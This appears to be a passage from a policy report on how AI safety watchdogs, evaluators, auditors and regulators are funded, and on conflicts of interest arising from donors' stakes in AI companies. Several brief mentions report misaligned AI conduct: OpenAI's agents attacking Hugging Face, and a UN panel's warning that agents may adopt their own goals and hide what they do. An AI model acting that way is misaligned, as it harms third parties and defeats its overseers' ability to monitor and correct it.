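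- METR agreed in principle to an independent review, but AISI had not settled the scope with it when the incident report came out. METR also receives some of its income from AISI, and it had apparently published no review by early December.
- The Commons science committee's chair wrote to the minister a month after AISI's disclosure. The letter asked about OpenAI's incident and did not mention AISI's.

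AISI was part of a government department at the time, as Dunton (2026) notes in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Ministers who promoted AI were therefore also responsible for the institute, and had little reason to look for its mistakes.

A private donor could pay for a proper investigation, but could not make AISI open its records or the companies share confidential details of their models. Aviation offers a better example. In 1974 the US Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the airline regulator. The board can subpoena evidence, and it regularly criticises the regulator as well as airlines and manufacturers. A similar body for AI could investigate a state institute and a company in the same way, and taxpayers could fund it.

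### States that pay for their own critics

The safety board is one of many public bodies whose job is to find fault with other parts of the state. These bodies, whose protections vary, are the best evidence against the claim that scrutiny of government needs private money.

| Body | Whom it scrutinises | Who pays | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Audit Office | Government departments and agencies | Parliament | Its head serves one ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses can end it early | It may not question the merits of policy aims |
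| US Government Accountability Office | Federal agencies and programmes | Congress | Its head serves one fifteen-year term | Congress can cut its budget |
| US utility consumer advocates | Power, gas and water companies, and the state regulators that set prices | Usually a charge on utilities, or the state budget | A legal right to take part in the regulator's cases | Governors or legislators often choose the head |
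| Finance Watch, a Brussels nonprofit | Banks and EU financial rules | EU grants, foundations and members | It refuses money from the financial industry | The EU can decide not to renew its grant |

Britain's National Audit Office comes close to satisfying the theory's test. Its head decides what to examine, and a commission of members of Parliament reviews its budget, so a ministry can't punish it for an unwelcome report. The head also serves a single term and can't hope for reappointment.

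This kind of independence still depends on legislators. In 2025, while the US Government Accountability Office was finding that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money, a House committee proposed cutting the office's budget by about half. Congress did not adopt the cut, but the office's staff could see that unwelcome findings might lead to budget cuts.

Some of the best evidence that public audits work comes from Brazil, where the federal government chose towns by lottery and audited their use of federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that an audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action more likely. The lottery makes the result convincing, because audited towns should otherwise have resembled the rest. But a national government risks less embarrassment when it audits towns than when it audits itself.

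Consumer advocates are a closer match for AI regulation, because they argue against an industry in front of its regulator. Many American states created them in the 1970s and 1980s, when energy prices were rising. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* that regulators tended to be tougher on electricity companies where an advocate took part. Part of the difference may be because states whose politics already favoured consumers were more likely to create advocates. Advocates still address the problem Stigler described, because a small charge on everybody's bill pays for an expert whom no single household would hire.

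The EU's funding of Finance Watch shows that a government can also support a critic outside the state. Finance Watch began in 2011, after members of the European Parliament complained that they heard almost only from the financial industry's lobbyists. A 2017 EU law provided up to €6 million over four years for Finance Watch and a similar group, and capped the EU's share at 60% of their costs. Both groups had struggled to find other stable donors with no links to finance, according to the law. An evaluation for the Commission found that the two had broadly met their aims, but influence on legislation is hard to measure, and the Commission was assessing its own programme.

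Auditors have already examined governments' use of AI. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) and found that 37% of the 87 that replied had deployed AI. These reports weaken the case that examining governments' use of AI requires private funders, at least outside the armed forces and intelligence agencies, where auditors publish much less.

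There are fewer examples of scrutiny of AI regulators. The US Government Accountability Office found in December 2024 that federal agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure had not fully measured those risks. The European Court of Auditors criticised the EU's AI investment and coordination that year. Neither audit assessed whether a state AI institute tests models well or has grown too close to AI companies. Utility advocates deal with AI companies mostly as large users of electricity, and Finance Watch's interest in AI is limited to finance.

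Parliamentary committees can move faster than auditors. The House of Commons letter also dealt with Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. The committee's chair called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it. The committee used public funding, not a donor's money, to challenge the government over the kind of tie that leads to regulatory capture.

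Legislative committees have small staffs and many subjects to cover, and their members belong to political parties. Auditors usually review policies after the event and, in Britain, can't say that a policy has the wrong goal. The National Audit Office therefore can't argue that the government should regulate AI companies much more strictly, or that it should not have an AI institute at all. Private money is hardest to replace for that sort of criticism, and for quick work on problems that no public body has yet noticed.

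### What only a state can do

A state can force a company to submit to scrutiny, which donors can't do, however independent they are. It can demand documents under threat of a fine, question witnesses under oath, and keep a model off the market. It can also share classified intelligence with its testers, which matters when they assess whether a model could help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons.

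The European Commission has had powers of this kind over general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and agents, since August 2, 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require a company to provide information about a model. The Commission can also evaluate the model, including by accessing its source code, if the information is not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law or if there may be a serious risk across the EU. It can fine a company that refuses.

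Unlike AISI, METR and Transluce, which need a company's consent, the Commission does not have to keep a company happy to get access to its next model. Outside auditors under the White House Accord depend on companies' voluntary commitments.

The Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so it could leave out a model that only the company's own staff use. The Commission may also hesitate to use its powers because European governments want investment from AI companies and good relations with Washington.

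The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. This could combine a state's power to compel access with the judgement of people outside government. The experts would have little reason to please the company, which couldn't dismiss them or deny them access, but they might still want to please the Commission in the hope of more work. Fixed appointments and a right to publish would reduce that pressure.

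Compelled access would help least in judging whether the Commission itself is doing its job. The European Court of Auditors could examine that without private money, but the models concerned might be years out of date by the time it reported. A donor-funded group could publish sooner, but would have to work mostly from public documents unless the law gave it a right to see more.

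## Case reports: watchdogs, lawsuits and advocacy

Unlike evaluators, groups that oppose an AI company rarely need its permission. They work mostly from public documents, court records and what insiders tell them, so the company can't punish them by cutting off access to its models. It can still pressure them by funding the organisation they work for or by demanding to know who else funds it.

### Grading the companies

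The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. The institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns for AI regulation, collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, and seven outside experts then graded each company. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four did worse and only Meta did better, according to the institute's two-page summary.

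The grades attract press coverage, such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but they haven't obviously improved the companies' behaviour. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to danger limits. Nobody can tell whether the companies would have retreated further without the Index.

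According to its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute accepts no money from AI companies or governments. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than half on grants to other charities. Some of that money came from an endowment that includes a 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin. An endowment protects a critic better than a yearly grant does. Buterin can't take his gift back after an unwelcome report, so the rehiring formula puts the cost of such a report at zero. Elon Musk paid for the institute's first grant programme about a decade ago, and the institute still gave his company xAI an F.

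The Future of Life Institute's campaigning is a bigger problem than its donors. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and low grades help make the case for regulation. One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth-led group that lobbies for AI laws. Another, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" on the same web page as the grades. Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that people who have argued for one side find it hard to judge fairly afterwards, even when they have nothing to gain.

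The ranking of the companies is therefore more credible than how harshly they were graded, because a campaign for regulation benefits from low grades for every company but not from putting Meta ahead of xAI. The institute keeps each grader's marks confidential, but publishing them without names would at least show how much the graders disagreed.

### Holding OpenAI to a deal

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, after it made 20 concessions. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the corporation can also stop the release of a model.

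Not For Private Gain, a campaign by Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), still considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. Outsiders can't tell how much such criticism influenced the concessions. In September 2026, the campaign published a review of whether OpenAI was keeping to the concessions (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

| Not For Private Gain's verdict | Concessions |
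|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant, with little public evidence either way | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Too early to say | 2 |
| Uncertain | 1 |

The three potential breaches concern whether the company puts safety first, whether it gives the nonprofit enough staff, and whether most of its directors are independent. The campaign found no public evidence that the safety committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff. A lack of staff would also matter for the embedded evaluations, because the committee is due to receive the findings that Transluce may not publish.

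The campaign's verdicts are milder than one might expect from an opponent. It gave OpenAI credit because the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model's release. This became public when the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk runs a competitor, but sworn testimony is useful whoever paid for the lawsuit. Lawsuits against AI companies therefore don't always need a disinterested funder, though a competitor will sue only over what hurts its own interests and may settle once it has what it wants.

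One concession allows California's attorney general to hire experts at the OpenAI nonprofit's expense. Organisations under scrutiny rarely pay for work by experts whom someone else chooses. However, the attorney general also approved the deal and might be reluctant to say it had failed. The Not For Private Gain campaign has no such reason to stay quiet, but only the attorneys general can enforce the agreement. The campaign's report lists its five authors but not their funders, which is a weakness because the campaign is asking OpenAI to be more open.

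### Investigations, lawsuits and whistleblowers

In June 2025, two watchdogs published *The OpenAI Files*, which collected documented concerns about OpenAI's leadership, governance and culture (Fortune, 2025). One of them, the Midas Project, had a single employee, its founder Tyler Johnston (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). The Midas Project takes no money from the companies it monitors or from their leaders. The report called for reforms to OpenAI's leadership and accountability, but it is hard to identify anything that OpenAI changed because of it.

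In 2026 LASST also filed a court brief, with 28 scholars and civil society groups, defending a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use to train their models. A district court had refused xAI's request to suspend the law during its legal challenge. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief and, in July, listed it as filed, with no ruling yet.

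Some plaintiffs can sue without foundation funding. By March 2026, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group. The families' lawyers can take a share of any damages. Florida's attorney general has also used public money to go to court over OpenAI's protections for minors. Donors matter more for cases like the one about training data, where many people each have a small stake and nobody stands to win a large payment.

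Whistleblowers often need a lawyer before they decide whether to speak. Whistleblower Aid, a legal nonprofit, represented the Meta employees who gave Congress documents about the company's research on risks to children. A Senate hearing followed in September 2025. A company can pay for an internal reporting line, but an employee can hardly rely on it for advice about whether to go to Congress. Written policies may not help much either. The Future of Life Institute's graders thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

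### Lobbying and the tax rules

American nonprofits usually register under one of two sections of the tax code, and the choice affects what they can do and how much a gift costs the donor.

| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare group |
|---|---|---|
| Can donors deduct gifts from taxable income? | Yes, above a small floor | No |
| Lobbying for or against laws | Limited | No fixed limit, if it serves the group's purpose |
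| Supporting or opposing candidates | Forbidden | Allowed, but not as the main activity |
| Research, ratings, lawsuits and records requests | Allowed | Allowed |

Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, including ballot measures. Suing a company, publishing its failings or asking an attorney general to enforce the law does not count, so a charity can do most of a watchdog's work without lobbying. Many charities choose to follow a formula that lets them spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with a budget of $2 million could spend $250,000, and one with $17 million or more would reach the ceiling.

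Suppose a donor in the top tax bracket earns $2 million and gives a charity $200,000. Since 2026, donors can't deduct gifts up to 0.5% of their income, which is $10,000 here. Deducting the other $190,000 saves the donor 35%, or $66,500, so the gift costs $133,500. For the same cost, the donor could give only $133,500 to a 501(c)(4) group, which can lobby without limit. The deduction therefore lets the donor give about 50% more for research or lawsuits than for unlimited lobbying. Companies can't deduct their lobbying costs either, but they can expect a commercial return on them.

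Private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying, and they must closely monitor how any 501(c)(4) group they fund spends the money. Some large donors also avoid politics to protect their reputations. Unlimited lobbying therefore depends heavily on individuals and companies.

Encode shows what a lobbying group with three full-time employees can achieve. It supported SB 53, a California law on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new safety framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and it can face penalties for breaking that framework. But Not For Private Gain found the new framework narrower than OpenAI's older voluntary one. The older document commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may" seek their input.

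### When the target is also a funder

New America, a Washington think tank, had a programme called Open Markets that studied monopolies and often criticised Google. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation had given New America about $21 million over the years, according to The Intercept (2017).

The first clash came in June 2016, when Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the power of large companies at an Open Markets conference. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who ran New America, was trying to get more support from Google. In an email to Barry Lynn, the head of Open Markets, she told him to "just THINK how you are imperiling funding for others" (quoted in Cohen 2018, *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*). Lynn replied that Open Markets had announced the event publicly and that it was not standard practice to warn companies about such events.

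A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion, and Lynn published a short statement praising the decision. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets, which had eight other full-time staff, would have to leave. Lynn said that Schmidt had complained to Slaughter and that Google's reaction caused the break.

Slaughter (2017), in *New America's Response to the New York Times*, called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the break "absolutely false" and blamed Lynn's repeated failure to be open with colleagues. In a later essay, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Slaughter pointed out that Open Markets had long attacked companies that funded other parts of New America. A consultant who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America found that most trusted its independence and didn't see donor pressure behind Lynn's departure. But Lynn's team had already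 left, and people who stay at an organisation may be more inclined to trust it.

It is unclear from the emails why Slaughter dismissed Lynn, but even on Slaughter's account, Google's money affected how New America treated the company's critics. Slaughter had wanted to review the statement first and give Google "a heads up", which would have let the company object before publication. Slaughter's earlier email also shows how a donor can put pressure on a programme it doesn't fund, because colleagues stand to lose their grants. Companies supplied only 12% of New America's revenue in 2016, but it was forecasting an $11 million fall in its net assets for the next year and could not easily afford to lose a large donor.

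New America now publishes how much each donor gives and for what purpose. It decided against an official policy on whether staff should warn donors about unwelcome work, so the warnings that caused the trouble could continue. Open Markets became an independent institute.

OpenAI's support for a child-safety campaign raised a similar problem in 2026. OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had been promoting rival California ballot measures on children's use of chatbots, but they joined forces in January, as KQED reported in *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. A state filing that month by OpenAI (2026) named the campaign the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, "sponsored by OpenAI", but some people involved had no idea that OpenAI was paying, according to Gizmodo. In March, EPIC and other groups urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its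 protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' right to sue.

### When the target fights back

In 2025, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, at his home while the California legislature was still debating SB 53. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests sent to Encode. Several concerned links with Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute. One was for the name of every funder, with amounts and dates, and another was for all documents and communications about SB 53.

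OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had been among the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode. Kwon called subpoenas routine, said lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Another OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

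Calvin answered that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Johnston received similar demands for himself and the Midas Project, which would have required him to hand over what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. He said neither he nor the group had any part in the case. Kwon replied that the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

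OpenAI had a fair reason to ask who funded the watchdogs. A competitor that secretly paid for a safety group's legal brief would have a serious conflict of interest, and American law lets most charities and advocacy groups keep their donors' names private. But OpenAI didn't need every document about a bill, or the names of a watchdog's sources, to learn who the funders were. Former employees may stop talking to a group if the company they left could obtain their messages. Watchdogs could remove OpenAI's best argument by voluntarily naming their large donors, while still refusing to reveal their sources.

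The subpoenas seem to have produced little. Kwon said most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, and SB 53 became law. But responding to the subpoenas took up the time of very small organisations, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of their professional life. Other groups may have decided not to criticise OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, which could become one of their largest donors and has also issued subpoenas to critics. A watchdog facing such an opponent needs money it can spend on lawyers at short notice, which a grant for a specific research project may not allow.

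NBC News's coverage of the subpoenas led to another argument about funding, when OpenAI complained that the journalist's pay came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (Tani 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). Tarbell places reporters in newsrooms and gets some of its money from the Future of Life Institute, which NBC's story mentioned. NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and its fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors. Tani found that the fellows had produced scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but advised editors to think twice about reporters whose pay comes from a group with a point of view.

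NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, but the connection gave readers little reason to doubt the central facts, because Kwon had published the subpoenas.

### Watching the regulators

Far fewer groups seem to scrutinise AI regulators than AI companies, though nobody appears to have counted them. One clear example from outside the AI safety field is Protect Democracy, a nonprofit concerned with abuses of government power. On September 1, 2026, it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices for records it had requested in August. The records concern the voluntary system under which the White House reviews advanced models before release, including which companies take part and what legal authority the system has, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

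A lawsuit for government records is a good use of outside money because anyone can read the documents it produces, whatever the funder's motives. American courts can also order the government to pay a successful requester's legal costs, so some public money goes to the government's critics without an official choosing them. But the requester has to pay its lawyers first, and the government can withhold classified information and trade secrets.

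Not For Private Gain does some similar work by criticising a deal that two attorneys general approved, though its main target is OpenAI. Neither group has examined the work of a government AI institute, and the public audits of AI policy left that out too. Donors who want more regulation may not want to pay for attacks on the few regulators that exist. Evaluators have the expertise, but at least one, METR, receives money from the UK institute. An independent donor may find this gap easier to fill than the shortage of lobbying money, because a charity can do the work with tax-deductible gifts.

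### Free but not impartial

Advocates tend to decide on their conclusion before they look at the evidence, so money from a disinterested donor makes them independent but not impartial. Encode, for example, was never likely to conclude that SB 53 was unnecessary, and its donors presumably knew that when they gave.

Courts and legislatures can still work with biased participants if the facts are accurate and both sides get a hearing, which is difficult when one side has much more money. Molly White, who tracks election spending, reports that Think Big, a group focused on AI policy, spent $6.3 million against Alex Bores, a candidate in a New York congressional primary, while Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $3.5 million supporting him. White says the contest mirrors the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has also given $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.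 So a company may pay for advocacy of rules it favours, but Anthropic can't be expected to fund a campaign against itself.

The objection is more serious for ratings, because readers take a grade as a judgement rather than an argument. Donors could address this by funding raters and campaigners separately and giving them different boards. They should also be open about how much the groups overlap. The Future of Life Institute published the AI Safety Index and helped to fund the fellowship of the reporter on NBC's story about the subpoenas, and Encode's founder was one of the Index's graders. Somebody who read the Index, the NBC story and a statement from Encode without knowing this might think that three unconnected organisations had reached similar views of OpenAI.

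## Case reports: private donors with stakes in AI companies

Watchdogs and unpaid evaluators rely on private donors, but several of the field's largest donors have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in May 2021. Anthropic also named Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, among the investors. The three supply much of the money behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, so these seemingly separate funders have ties to the same company.

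### What the largest funders own

Cari Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake, worth $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle that reinvests the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). A spokesperson said they wanted to avoid profiting personally, but the couple have not disclosed which nonprofit received the shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

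The transfer removes the couple's personal gain, but they still have a reason to want Anthropic to do well, because the nonprofit will have more to spend on causes they care about if the shares rise. Outsiders can't tell who decides when the nonprofit sells its shares, or whether it pays anyone who evaluates Anthropic. Moskovitz's fortune originally came from Facebook, now Meta, so any Meta shares the couple still own would give them a stake in another AI company.

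Coefficient also has personal ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Tuna and Moskovitz gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017, the year Karnofsky joined its board. Many of Coefficient's staff are involved in, or personally close to, organisations that benefit from its grants, according to its *Conflict of Interest Policy*. The policy aims to have staff handle such cases openly and fairly.

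Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that others have in Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). But Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for much of the new giving. An organisation that hopes to direct billions from Anthropic's founders has a reason not to offend them, much as an evaluator has a reason to please a client who might rehire it.

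Tallinn invested early in both Anthropic and DeepMind, which Google later bought, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Tallinn wants to fund work on liability laws and speed limits that could make Anthropic less valuable, so the giving doesn't look like an attempt to protect that investment. But Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. Although seven outside experts did the grading and the grade was modest, the tie makes the Index's ranking of companies a little less trustworthy.

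Schmidt Sciences spends the wealth of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, most of which comes from Google. Its grantees therefore have a conflict of interest when they evaluate Google's models, and a less obvious one when they evaluate a rival's. Longview Philanthropy mostly directs other donors' money, so its independence depends on what those donors own.

The OpenAI Foundation has by far the largest stake. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly in OpenAI shares and rights to acquire more, according to *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (产经前哨, 2026), an AI-written summary of its tax filing. It gave away about $41 million across all its causes that year, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held, but approved $1 billion in grants during eight months of 2026. Largely the same people govern the foundation and the company, so the two are not really independent. The foundation describes its AI resilience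 programme as support for "practical technical solutions", which could include basic research but hardly lawsuits or help for whistleblowers.

### Anthropic's founders and employees

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made several pools of charitable money much easier to value. The table gives rough values at the initial price of $83 a share, based on figures in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

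| Pool | Rough value | Whose shares | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | The company's | Anthropic has announced no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges | $20bn | Employees' | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $46bn | The company's | It depends on what employees give |
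| Founders' pledges | $112bn | The seven founders' | The pledges aren't binding, and the founders haven't chosen recipients |

Most of this money will go to other causes. But if all four pools gave away 10% a year, the rate Berger used to project $40 billion in annual giving, 7.5% of those gifts would equal the AI safety field's total expected funding for 2026. Anthropic's shares could soon be the field's main source of money.

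Anthropic matches its employees' donations, which makes the company's money hard to separate from theirs. It adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee gives, and one for each share a newer employee gives. On these estimates, the company would supply about 70% of the combined total. A group that accepts donations from employees but not from the company needs to decide how to treat the match.

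The Public Benefit Fund is company money, because Anthropic owns it. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, so the fund's size is tied to Anthropic's success.

The founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Anthropic's share prospectus. Any group that hopes to receive some of the money therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the founders. Keeping the pledges wouldn't end the founders' stake either. They would still own a fifth of their present equity, worth about $28 billion at the initial price, or $4 billion each on average. Employees may also hold on to shares for a long time. Even before the listing, many seemed to think that the market undervalued Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it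 go?*

### How a stake could affect a grant

The founders' equity was worth about $140 billion at the initial price. If a damning safety report lowered the share price by 1%, together they would lose $1.4 billion on paper, about three-quarters of what the whole field expects to receive in 2026. Counting only the shares they haven't pledged, each founder would still lose about $40 million. Nobody has shown that safety reports move share prices that much, but donors who believe that one might would have a financial reason not to fund it.

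A stake can also make a donor welcome criticism of a competitor. Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, and the following summer OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A report that embarrassed OpenAI might have helped Anthropic, in which Coefficient's main donors had invested. The request suggests that OpenAI didn't consider this tie disqualifying.

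Friendships and career plans can create conflicts of interest even when nobody owns shares. A grantmaker may not want to fund work that attacks a friend's employer. Karnofsky moved to Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease. Coefficient also funds MATS, a training programme which reports that 80% of its former students go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. A young researcher who might apply to Anthropic has a reason to soften criticism of it, whoever funds the research.

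Donors can share beliefs with AI companies without having a financial stake in them. Campos and Schiff describe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first institutes to study the dangers of advanced AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the institute's lead donor. Thiel then became DeepMind's first investor. The people who feared advanced AI and some of those building it therefore shared a backer and many ideas from the start, and critics have called AI safety a "near-monoculture".

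A donor who believes that careful companies should lead the industry may prefer to fund research that helps those companies rather than a campaign to halt their work. Selling every share wouldn't change that preference. A donor who expects disaster may instead reward alarming results. When donors share a belief, only money from people who don't share it can correct for its effect on what gets funded.

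### Whether a charity in the middle helps

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the members of the AI Evaluator Forum on the grounds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also give to charities, the charities help to set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman argues that putting a charity between the investors and the evaluators doesn't remove the investors' influence. Five days later, Bak-Coleman published narrower, more detailed criticisms of the Forum's standard.

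One example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley has worked for OpenAI, for Longview, and for the Georgetown centre that Coefficient funds. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

Bak-Coleman then asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the groups that inspected them. METR's test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the work materially less. Bak-Coleman implies that most people would trust the oil inspectors' work less, and asks why AI should be different.

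In the post, Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some donors have given their stakes to charity and some staff have sold their shares. Bak-Coleman answers that the problem is the structure, not anyone's conduct or intentions, and that the public has to see the evaluators as legitimate.

A transfer changes the structure when it changes who profits, so that answer is too hasty. Tuna and Moskovitz deserve some credit for giving up personal gains, and would deserve more if outsiders could see where the shares went. Links between organisations show who could influence whom, but not whether they did, and the links vary a great deal. METR, for instance, had received no recent money from Coefficient when Todd described its finances in early 2025.

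Bak-Coleman also doesn't propose another source of money. An evaluator that refused every donor connected with AI might have to charge the companies it evaluates, which would probably make it less independent. But the oil comparison does show that money isn't independent just because it comes from a charity, so readers need to know what the charity's donors own.

### The UN's AI panel

The United Nations has had the same problem. On September 21, 2026, its 40-member scientific panel on AI published an assessment of the attack on Hugging Face. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

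Others had already questioned the panel's independence. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, pointed out that the panel had named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders without giving amounts. They argued that naming donors does not by itself manage their influence. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had noted that the panel's founding document did not set out how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure. At the UN's scientific panels on climate and biodiversity, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

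One of the named funders has a tie to an AI company. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group the fund belongs to, committed $1.5 million to buy Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. The Ford Foundation committed $5 million to the same purchase. Both holdings were tiny relative to Anthropic's size, and they may not be the ties Ahmed meant.

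The panel's findings would not have pleased an investor in OpenAI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) attributes the attack partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity and warns that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. An investor in Anthropic might have minded less, though the warning about training applies to the whole industry. The conflicts are therefore a reason to ask for more disclosure, not evidence that the panel softened its conclusions. The UN could have avoided much of the trouble by publishing each donor's contribution and AI holdings before the first assessment.

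### When one funder supplies most of the money

Coefficient supplied most of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 and probably will again in 2026. Even a donor with no shares in any AI company could narrow the range of work in the field by giving on that scale.

When Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, stopped funding some causes, it estimated that they made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, but the effect on the recipients was much larger. Todd's list of excluded groups includes many Republican-leaning think tanks, researchers on digital sentience, and Yudkowsky's institute. He guessed that such groups had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and that in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did.

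Even a good funder makes mistakes, and when it dominates a field, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on its view that technical safety research was becoming more valuable, while the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some of that research. Coefficient also estimates that the grants it recommends to other donors do 2–5 times as much good per dollar as the next grants Good Ventures would make. Although Coefficient published that estimate in an appeal for more donors, the estimate still suggests that a second opinion is very valuable.

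Counting donors can make the field look more varied than it is, because donors who share an adviser may make much the same choices. Coefficient advises over 20 individual donors on AI safety, and one of its staff has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously assess grants in the field.

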